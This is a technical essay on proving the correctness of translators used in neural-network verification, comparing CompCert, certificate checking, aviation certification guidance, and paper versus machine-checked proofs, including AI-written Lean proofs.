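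For the theorem, Leroy requires only that, if S never performs an undefined operation, every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S. Any specification that holds for all behaviours of S then holds for C too. The compiled code may have fewer possible behaviours than the source because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. The condition about undefined operations is there because a compiler may delete a division by zero if the program never uses the result.

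A network translation may over-approximate the original network, meaning that it may add behaviours but must not lose any. The verifier proves a property of the translated constraints, but users run the original network, so the proof would not cover a lost behaviour. A compiler must not add behaviours, because a C programmer proves a property of the source program and then runs the translated one.

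In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids programs whose result depends on any of the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour or 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour listed in the C standard. Each program prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for a checksum that differed from the majority.

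Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation off. The totals don't rank the compilers, because the researchers spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded well to bug reports.

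Six of CompCert's bugs led to wrong code, and all six were in a front end that had no proof. One affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled program returned "false". Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert generated code with −44,432 in that field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The assembler rejected the code, so no faulty program resulted.

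The researchers also found a handful of crashes. But CompCert had none of the optimiser bugs they had found in every other compiler. After about six years of processor time, they could not make the early 2011 development version produce wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found a similar pattern in later faults. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. For example, a faulty test of whether two registers were the same made CompCert generate wrong code for copying memory on four processor families. Monniaux and Boulmé blame this partly on a lack of systematic testing.

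They also describe errors in the definitions behind the proof. For several instructions, the Coq description omitted a register that the instruction overwrites. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers, but a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct and still got wrong code.

The theorem also holds only under its assumptions. CompCert's original proof covered only programs compiled as a single module. While extending it to programs split over several files, researchers found that version 2.4 could miscompile such a program so that it printed 2 instead of 0. The faulty analysis was part of a proved pass, but the theorem didn't cover its use on programs compiled in separate files.

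This evidence has two further limits when applied to neural networks. Csmith did not generate floating-point code, which is most of what an ordinary network runs. Good testing can also make a simple compiler almost as reliable as a verified one. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert and through GCC and Clang without optimisation. He found no errors in CompCert and one in GCC. Another million programs revealed no errors in any of the three. He points out that CompCert generates faster code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and that with optimisation on, those two would miscompile a few programs in a million.

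A proof therefore seems more useful the more a translator rearranges the network. Writing out a network's constraints neuron by neuron is like compiling without optimisation, while merging layers, deleting empty regions or simplifying the network before verification is more like optimising. Mistakes in these steps are harder to find by testing.

### Checking each output instead of the translator

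Translation validation leaves the translator unproved and checks each of its outputs. A second program, the validator, receives the original and the translation and tries to confirm that they mean the same. If the validator has a proof that it never wrongly says yes, then, as Leroy shows, the following combination is as trustworthy as a proved translator:

```
safe_translate(N):
    F = translate(N)                    (no proof)
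    if validate(N, F) then return F     (validator proved correct)
    else report an error
```

CompCert uses this method to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables that are in use at the same time must not share a register. Finding a good assignment is a graph-colouring problem, and the heuristics for it are hard to prove correct. Checking an assignment is easy, because the checker only has to confirm that variables in use at the same time have different registers. CompCert therefore finds the assignment with unproved code, checks it with a short program proved correct in Coq, and stops compiling if the check fails.

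The same division of labour would work for the empty regions in Aleksandrov and Völlinger's list. An unverified solver could find them, and a verified checker could confirm that each one is empty before deleting it.

Leroy also describes certifying compilers, which output a proof along with the code. The Python program for active corners works similarly, since it writes a new PVS proof for each path.

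Marabou's certificates don't cover the step that translates the network file into constraints. A validator for that step would read the file and compare each neuron with its row in Marabou's matrix, so it would detect a missing bias.

Such a validator would do almost the same work as the translator, and proving the translator correct directly might be just as easy. Validation saves the most effort when an answer is much harder to find than to check.

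### What changes when the translator has a proof

If a translator provably preserves every input–output pair of any network it accepts, a verifier's result about the constraints it produces becomes a theorem about the original network. This holds for any property of inputs and outputs, so one proof of the translation covers every such specification.

Developers don't need to prove the translation correct again after retraining a network. This helps those who alternate between training and verification, as Teuber and colleagues did with their cruise-control network. Developers still have to run the verifier on each new set of weights, and the theorem no longer applies if they add a type of layer that the translation doesn't accept.

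Proving the translator correct also makes a failed check easier to interpret. When a verifier returns a counterexample, the developer can run the network on it. If the network behaves correctly on that input, the false counterexample could come from a translation bug, a loose approximation, rounding or a mistake in the verifier. The proof rules out a translation bug and, if the translation is exact, a loose approximation too.

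Coq's lra tactic is a decision procedure, so if it rejects a goal about an exactly translated network, rather than running out of time or memory, the goal should be false. The developer then has to change the network or the property.

Translation bugs that lose behaviours are more dangerous because they lead to "unsat", which leaves no counterexample to run. Using several verifiers may not reveal them. Yang, Chen and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they suggest that compilers' different internal representations explain this. Network verifiers, however, often share the steps that prepare their input. Cordeiro and colleagues describe CAISAR, a platform that can translate one specification into VNN-LIB for many verifiers. If this translation narrowed the range of permitted inputs, every verifier could correctly answer "unsat" for the narrower range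 and miss a counterexample outside it. A proof would be most valuable for shared steps like this.

Running a proved translator from A to B and then another from B to C also gives a proved translation from A to C. Leroy notes that every intermediate language then needs a formal semantics. Both proofs must also use the same semantics for B, which is easiest within one proof assistant. The ONNX converter by Gummersbach and colleagues and the translation into affine pieces are both in Coq.

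The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct in Isabelle, ran into this problem with CompCert. Its proof uses a different logic, so they couldn't be certain that it made the same assumptions about C as their own proof. CompCert also made the kernel slower. They kept GCC and use a tool chain that proves the compiled binary retains the meaning of the C code. Anyone connecting the Coq converter to the Imandra certificate checker would likewise have to show that both define the meaning of a network in the same way.

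### When a certificate for each run is enough

A company that wants to deploy one controller gains little from a proof that the translator is correct for every network. Checking the translation of its own network would give the same assurance about that network, usually with less proof work, and its developers could keep improving the translator without repairing a proof after every change. Komendantskaya points to a precedent in SMT solvers, whose developers also chose to check evidence for each answer instead of proving the solver correct.

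The main practical drawback is that a check can fail even when the translation is right. The C++ checker rejected parts of Marabou's proofs for 16 correct answers, and the PVS script fails on (x + 1)² but succeeds on the same polynomial multiplied out. Leroy notes that no validator for ordinary programs can recognise every correct translation, because the problem is undecidable. For ReLU networks and linear constraints the problem is decidable, but a complete check may take too long. When a check fails or takes too long, the user has no evidence for a translation that may well be correct.

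A translator can be proved correct and still be useless. As Leroy remarks, even a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified. So users also need to know which inputs the translator will accept and whether it can finish translating them. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's translation accepts every ReLU network in their model, but for most of them the list of regions would be far too long to compute.

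A general translation theorem could also serve as a lemma in a machine-checked version of the theorem behind VerSAILLE, which covers every network that stays within a control envelope. Certificates could not replace that lemma, because each covers only an individual network. A translation theorem also adds nothing to the running time, whereas checking a certificate can take longer than the search itself, as it did in Imandra.

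Certificates remain the better choice for checking a verifier's search. One general proof looks better for the code that writes out layers as constraints, because that code is short and every run depends on it. Simplifications made before the search fall between these two cases, and validation may suit them best. CompCert combines the methods in much the same way.

### Proved links and trusted links

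The cases differ in which step they prove, so their guarantees can't be compared directly. Every case in the table also depends on the proof assistant and hardware working correctly, and on definitions that match what they are supposed to describe.

| Case | Step with a machine-checked proof | What the proof covers | Main parts still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Coq) | C syntax tree to assembly syntax tree | every program it compiles | parts of the front end, assembler, linker, Coq's program extraction |
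| ONNX converter (Coq) | network file to Coq network | every network it accepts | agreement between its definition of ONNX and the software that runs the network |
| Affine pieces (Coq) | layers to a list of regions and maps | every network it accepts, on inputs that the regions cover | coverage of all inputs, rounding |
| Vehicle (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle, Imandra) | network property to system safety | every network with the property | Marabou, Vehicle's compiler, rounding |
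| Active corners (PVS) | definition of a collision to a simple test | one path and one rectangle, and only the claim that the test misses no collision | PVS's decision procedures, rounding of the path |
| VerSAILLE (KeYmaera X) | control envelope to system safety | every controller within the envelope | network verifier, Mathematica, paper proof that joins the results |
| Marabou checker (Imandra) | certificate to "no solution" | every certificate it accepts | step from network file to constraints, preprocessing, rounding in the deployed network |
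| Binarised networks (CakeML) | solver's proof to "no solution" | every proof it accepts | program that writes the counting rules |

Only the two Coq projects on networks prove that a translation of the network itself is correct. The other results complement them but use different proof assistants and different definitions of a network.

### Tool qualification and certification guidance

Regulators address the trusted base through tool qualification, which requires evidence that engineers can rely on a tool's output without checking it themselves. For conventional airborne software, the standard DO-178C has companion documents on tool qualification (DO-330) and formal methods (DO-333). The rules are stricter for a tool that could introduce an error into the airborne software, such as a compiler, than for one that could only fail to detect an error, such as a verifier. Under DO-333, formal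 analysis can replace some testing if the method is sound.

These standards don't fit trained networks well, so a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a new one, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains the problem: engineers can trace conventional source code back to functional requirements but can't directly do this for the weights that training produces.

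The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. It will also exclude functions at assurance levels A and B, the two most critical. A later issue is to add reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, as the highway network did. The first issue will therefore leave out some of the controllers for which a safety proof would be most valuable.

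The presentation describes the draft's approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted error rates. It mentions neither tool qualification nor machine-checked proof. The target publication date was June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026.

In a paper for an aviation conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that if people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

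EASA's proposal concerns AI-based tools that approved organisations use, which don't include verifiers such as Marabou, but the same reasoning would support checking certificates. A proved checker independently verifies Marabou's search, so most of the scrutiny could move from Marabou to the checker. The checker doesn't cover the step from the network file to the constraints, so that step would need a proved translator or validator.

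EASA is still developing its wider rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, to align aviation rules with the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of its latest guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and asked for comments by 12 August. In the September paper, EASA asks how developers verify a model's performance, robustness and ability to generalise beyond its training data. The paper lists robustness testing among the relevant evidence but does not mention formal proof.

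Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, makes no provision for neural networks in safety systems. Three newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the more general ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The term "formal methods" covers both a Coq theorem and an answer from a network verifier that has not itself been proved correct.

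Fink and colleagues also describe how a specification should develop according to these documents. A safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal-methods expert encodes it for a tool. The expert translates by hand, which carries the same risks as the manual encodings that Vehicle is meant to replace. CERN eventually wants tools that safety and control engineers can use directly, and these would need an automatic translation instead.

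Another draft standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

A machine-checked proof can therefore already support the certification of conventional software, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that regulators have had to write guidelines as more designs arrive with formal proofs. The role of such a proof is less clear for a neural network in an aircraft, because ED-324 is still a draft and EASA's specifications are still a proposal. A developer with a Coq or PVS theorem would have to agree with the authority on what the theorem counts as evidence for, and would still need evidence about training data, performance in operation and human oversight.

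## What formal proof costs compared with a geometric argument

Certification authorities may come to accept machine-checked proofs about neural networks, but developers will write them only if the effort is reasonable. The usual alternative is an argument on paper, often with a picture, backed by tests. Both kinds of proof exist for the translation of a ReLU network into regions and affine maps, so we can compare them directly.

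### A page of proof on paper

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm for nearly the same translation as Aleksandrov and Völlinger's. The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each output neuron applies max(0, min(1, x)), which keeps its output in the same range. For each hidden neuron, the algorithm tries both "off", adding the constraint that the neuron's weighted sum is ≤ 0, and "on", adding the constraint that it is ≥ 0. For each output neuron, it tries three cases.

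Preto and Finger want the list of regions partly as a step towards a lattice representation, a formula that contains only affine functions, maxima and minima. For the toy network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose pieces are 0, x and 1, this formula is

max(0, min(x, 1)).

A further translation turns such formulas into Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1.

The lattice representation is the maximum of a set of minima, one for each region. Each region's minimum is taken over all pieces that are at least as large as the region's own piece throughout that region. The resulting formula equals the network's function if the list has the lattice property: for any two regions i and j, some piece is at most piece i throughout region i and at least piece j throughout region j. Without this property, the formula can be too large at some points, and splitting some regions further fixes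 this.

The correctness proof on paper takes about a page and has two lemmas. The first states that the regions cover every input and that their interiors don't overlap. The second states that the affine map on each region equals the network's output there, and its proof is an induction over the layers. The proof of coverage is one sentence long. A neuron's weighted sum is always at most 0 or at least 0, so at least one case applies at every step. Aleksandrov and Völlinger left coverage unproved in Coq, so the paper proof establishes more than the Coq theorem does, but it isn't machine-checked.

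Preto and Finger also ran the algorithm on 1,100 random networks. The largest number of regions was 1,852, for a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons, although a network of that size has more than three quadrillion combinations of cases. For networks with 50 neurons arranged in ten layers of five, the maximum was 228. Only one of the 1,100 lists lacked the lattice property. The paper doesn't report comparing the lists' outputs with those of the networks, so the experiment provides evidence about size and the lattice property but little evidence about correctness.

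### Where the picture leaves something out

A worked example in the paper shows how easily a drawing hides a degenerate region. The network has two inputs, and one combination of hidden cases gives the constraints

4/3·x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 + 1/2 ≥ 0,

with x1 − x2 + 1 as the output before the cut-off. Preto and Finger write that only the case where this output lies between 0 and 1 has a non-empty region. But the case "at least 1" requires x1 ≥ x2, and the point (0, 0) satisfies that along with both constraints. This region is a single point, invisible in a picture. It does no harm, because both cases give the output 1 there. A proof assistant would still reject the claim that the region is empty, and a program that counts non-empty regions would include it.

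The argument that interiors don't overlap has a similar gap. The argument is that the constraints of two different regions first differ at some neuron, where one region has "≤ 0" and the other "≥ 0", so the two can share at most a boundary. But suppose a neuron h = ReLU(x − 1/2) feeds a second neuron ReLU(2h). For x between 0 and 1/2, h is 0, so the second neuron's weighted sum is also 0. Its "off" and "on" cases add the constraints 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≥ 0, which are always true, so both regions are the entire interval from 0 to 1/2.

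The lemma still holds if two lists of constraints that describe the same points count as one region. Anyone formalising it would have to choose that reading explicitly. The Coq development avoids the problem by letting regions overlap as long as their maps agree.

A more serious error occurs in a shortcut that skips impossible cases. To decide whether a neuron can ever be on, the printed test computes the largest value of its weighted sum when the neuron's inputs range from 0 to 1, as the network's inputs do. But neurons beyond the first layer receive the previous layer's outputs, which can exceed 1. For example, a network might compute h = ReLU(2x) in its first layer and ReLU(h − 3/2) in its second. The second weighted sum is negative for every h between 0 and 1, so the test would delete the "on" case. Yet h can reach 2, and the neuron is on for every x above 3/4, so those inputs would have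 no region.

The formula may just be a notation error that doesn't appear in the program. But the theorem that the shortcuts preserve correctness is false for the test as printed, and Preto and Finger support it with only a short argument. Coq would have rejected the general definition immediately, because each function's type includes the dimension of its input. Running the program might not have revealed the mistake, because every hidden layer in the experiments had as many neurons as the network had inputs, so the dimensions matched.

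Other steps are correct on paper but still take long proofs in a proof assistant. The Coq development must express x ≥ 0 as −x ≤ 0, and each later substitution must handle the signs correctly. Two neurons side by side are easy to draw, but combining them in Coq took many lemmas about block matrices. While working in PVS, Kheterpal and colleagues discovered that they needed clipping, because an inequality between two points on a path can reverse outside the stretch under consideration.

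The two correctness arguments and the two kinds of test would catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Paper proof | Counting regions | Comparing outputs on random inputs | Coq theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong affine map on a region | if a reader notices | only by chance | very likely | yes |
| inputs that no region covers | if a reader notices | only by chance | likely, unless the gap is tiny | no |
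| program differs from the algorithm | no | only by chance | likely | yes, because the program is what the theorem is about |
| rounding in the deployed network | no | no | sometimes | no |

### Measuring the extra length

The usual measure of the effort of formalisation is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal text divided by the length of its informal source. Freek Wiedijk, who defined it in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, compresses both files first so that long names and blank lines don't distort the result. He named it after N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof checker Automath and had observed that the factor may be 10 or 20 but doesn't grow over the course of a book.

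Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) write in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* that a formal proof is typically 4 times as long as the informal text, and that 10 times is not unusual. Their own formalisation was shorter than the original paper, even though 53 of its roughly 240 lines prove steps that the paper left out. They credit good automation and a library that already contained the background theory. The comparison somewhat favours the formalisation, because the original paper also contains a literature review and a bibliography.

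*Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) reports formal proofs about 4 times the size of the informal ones for both theorems, with 1,000 and 1,500 lines of formal proof for about six pages of text each. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), the ratio is about 12 for the incompleteness theorems, or 8.4 for the core of the first theorem alone. Three developments in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) have ratios of about 13, 21 and 25, counted in lines.

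The factor also depends on the proof assistant. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates a factor of 19.9 for Dirichlet's theorem in Metamath, which stores every inference rather than just a script for finding them. The same formal proof can also have a high or a low factor depending on how tersely its source is written. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls the measure "highly inexact" and gives a factor of at least 20 for one proof, compared with the 3 to 6 that others usually report.

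Aleksandrov and Völlinger give no line counts, so the factor for the Coq translation can't be calculated. As a rough indication, the easy half of the Farkas lemma took nearly 200 lines in Imandra, and the safety argument for the dosing device took about 1,200 in Rocq, although both are short on paper. The low factor for the union-closed theorem suggests that much of this work only has to be done once. The next person to prove a translation correct in Coq can reuse the existing formalizations of block matrices and polyhedra.

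### Writing, checking and maintaining a proof

Few projects record how long a proof took to write. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports 284 days for 80 pages of mathematical logic, or half a week per page, with a de Bruijn factor of 3.3 after compression. Leroy estimated that the early CompCert verified C compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about three quarters of which were correctness proof. A translator for ReLU networks is far smaller than a C compiler, so its proof should take much less time.

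Checking a finished proof is usually fast. The longest PVS certificate for a flight path took about a minute. Checking becomes slow when each step leaves a long search to an automatic solver, as in an older Lean version of Book I of Euclid's *Elements*. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, found that checking this version took more than 7.3 hours, and 7 of its 48 propositions did not finish within an hour each. Their own proofs of the same propositions use smaller steps, and Lean checks all 48 in 13.3 minutes. A developer who recompiles after every change would notice that difference more than a few extra lines of proof.

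Formal proofs need maintenance when the network or the proof software changes. A changed network needs new certificates, but not a new proof of the translator. When the proof assistant or its library changes, even a proof of an unchanged theorem can stop working. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a collection of textbook exercises in Lean. If Mathlib, Lean's main library, renames or restructures a definition, someone has to update the affected statements, and a second person has to review them again. Many of the best AI system's failures in the study also arose because Mathlib had changed since the model was trained.

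A paper proof needs no such upkeep, but its author gets no warning when a change to the algorithm invalidates it. Preto and Finger's shortcuts are such a change. In Coq, adding them would have broken the correctness proof until somebody repaired the proof or the test.

### Geometry proofs written by AI

By late 2026 AI systems had made formal proofs much cheaper to write. Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 fills in Lean proofs of Euclid's propositions from an outline. An expert first checks that the outline matches Euclid's text. Pistis then splits each step into smaller lemmas until an automatic solver can prove each one within 30 seconds. On 15 test propositions it succeeded in all 45 runs, each within about three and a half hours, at an average cost of $15.60 per proof. Without these tools, the same model proved only 6 of the 15 propositions, with 12 hours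 allowed per attempt. The price excludes the expert's time, but it is still far below the cost of half a week of skilled work per page.

In *MECHGEO*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write the formal statements as well. Claude Opus 4.8 translated 200 geometry problems from English into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then had two hours per problem to prove the statement or refute it with a counterexample. It proved 145 and refuted 45, leaving 10 undecided.

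The method combines planning with algebra. The model first looks for a geometric argument and then turns selected steps into polynomial equations between coordinates. A computer algebra system searches for multipliers that derive the goal from the hypotheses, and Lean checks the result. For instance, x = y and y = 1 together imply x² = 1, because

x² − 1 = (x + 1)(x − y) + (x + 1)(y − 1),

and both terms on the right are zero. These multipliers serve the same purpose as the ones in Marabou's certificates, and they matter a great deal in practice. With the weaker model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system proved 73 of 231 statements, but only 29 without the computer algebra system and 19 when the researchers also removed the tools for converting geometry to coordinates.

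Although none of this work concerns neural networks, a current system could probably write the coverage proof missing from the Coq translation. The proof is an induction over layers with linear inequalities, which looks easier than most Olympiad geometry.

### Checked proofs of the wrong statement

A proof that takes little effort is only useful if it proves the intended statement, and geometry shows how hard that is to judge. The phrase "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the infinite line, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between B and C. A human reader can tell from a diagram which is meant, but Lean accepts a formalization of any of the three.

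Shen and colleagues asked three experts to compare the 200 Lean statements with the original problems. The experts judged 157 statements faithful by majority vote, but the system then refuted 22 of these. It also proved 17 statements that the experts had judged unfaithful, so a Lean proof did not show that a translation was correct either.

Fourteen of the 43 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads had false Lean statements, usually because they omitted a condition about degenerate cases or the order of points. In a 2007 problem, the formal version of "ABCD is a parallelogram" allowed all four corners to lie on one line. After experts added the missing conditions, the system proved all fourteen.

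Errors like these also occur in algebra. Lee and colleagues gave AI systems all 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could retry after each error message, produced statements that Lean accepted for 95.5% of the exercises, but an AI judge rated only 51.2% of its files faithful. Because the judge is fallible, at least two people check each statement before it enters the published collection. The team found this checking the most labour-intensive part of the project, and had finished 430 exercises by the time of the paper. Geometric exercises were particularly awkward. Those on the regular 17-gon begin with ordinary algebra, but the later ones need a formal definition of a construction with straightedge and compass.

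A developer who asked an AI system to prove a network translator correct would also risk getting a proof of something other than what they intended. The system might prove the original and translated networks equal only for inputs that some region covers, as the existing Coq theorem does. It might also make a small mistake in defining ReLU or the order of the layers. As proofs take less work to produce, reading definitions and theorem statements becomes a larger share of the work that remains.

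Searching for counterexamples helps, as it did in geometry, and network definitions are easy to test because they can be run. A user could compare the outputs of the formal network and the PyTorch model on the same inputs. They could also try to prove a property that is known to be false. If the proof succeeds, something is wrong with the definitions.

### Checked proofs by a different argument

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, the checked proof may not follow the written one. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's proposition that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer and derives a contradiction, but a Lean proof can skip his argument by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

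In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem without exposing the error in the written proof.

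Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean version uses five. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem, but it doesn't confirm this lemma as printed. The researchers don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. They also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem in the worst case, though a reader of a particular paper can often ask the author.

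If the formal proof uses a different argument from the written one, this is usually harmless to someone who uses a verified translator, because the guarantee depends only on the statement proved. The difference matters when developers reuse steps from the written proof. If a machine-checked proof covered only Preto and Finger's basic algorithm, a programmer who implemented the paper's shortcuts would have no guarantee for them.

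Formalising a proof can also reveal flaws in the written argument if each formal step has to match a sentence. Using this method on the first three books of the *Elements*, Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translated text. One cites the proposition on halving an angle instead of the one on halving a line. The same method would have flagged the overlapping regions in Preto and Finger's lemma.

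### When paper and tests are enough

The errors that formalisation reveals in published proofs are often small. Formalising Szemerédi's and Roth's theorems revealed only minor inaccuracies in the standard presentations. Preto and Finger's slips are also easy to fix, and their basic algorithm is right. Their page of proof proves coverage and explains why the translation works, which a reader would have trouble extracting from a Coq script.

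Tests also exercise parts of the system that neither proof covers, such as the parser and the rounding, because they run the actual program on an actual network file. A translation is easier to test than most software because the original network gives the right answer for every input. If the faulty shortcut left a quarter of the inputs without a region, 20 random inputs would miss the gap only 0.3% of the time. If the gap covered a thousandth of the inputs, 1,000 random inputs would miss it 37% of the time, and 10,000 would miss it about once in 20,000 attempts.

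Random testing stops working in higher dimensions. With ten inputs, a gap that covers a tenth of each input's range takes up only one ten-billionth of the space. Random tests would almost never hit it, but a verifier that relied on the list of regions would miss every violation inside it. Choosing test points near the boundaries between regions improves the odds of finding a gap, but only for mistakes the tester has thought of.

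A clear paper proof and a direct comparison of outputs are a sensible choice for a research prototype, or for a translation whose output another tool will check anyway. Preto and Finger had such a proof and could have added the comparison in an afternoon. A translator that many safety arguments share is a better candidate for Coq, especially if its developers keep adding shortcuts. Without Coq, they would need a new informal argument for each shortcut, which is the kind of argument Preto and Finger got wrong.
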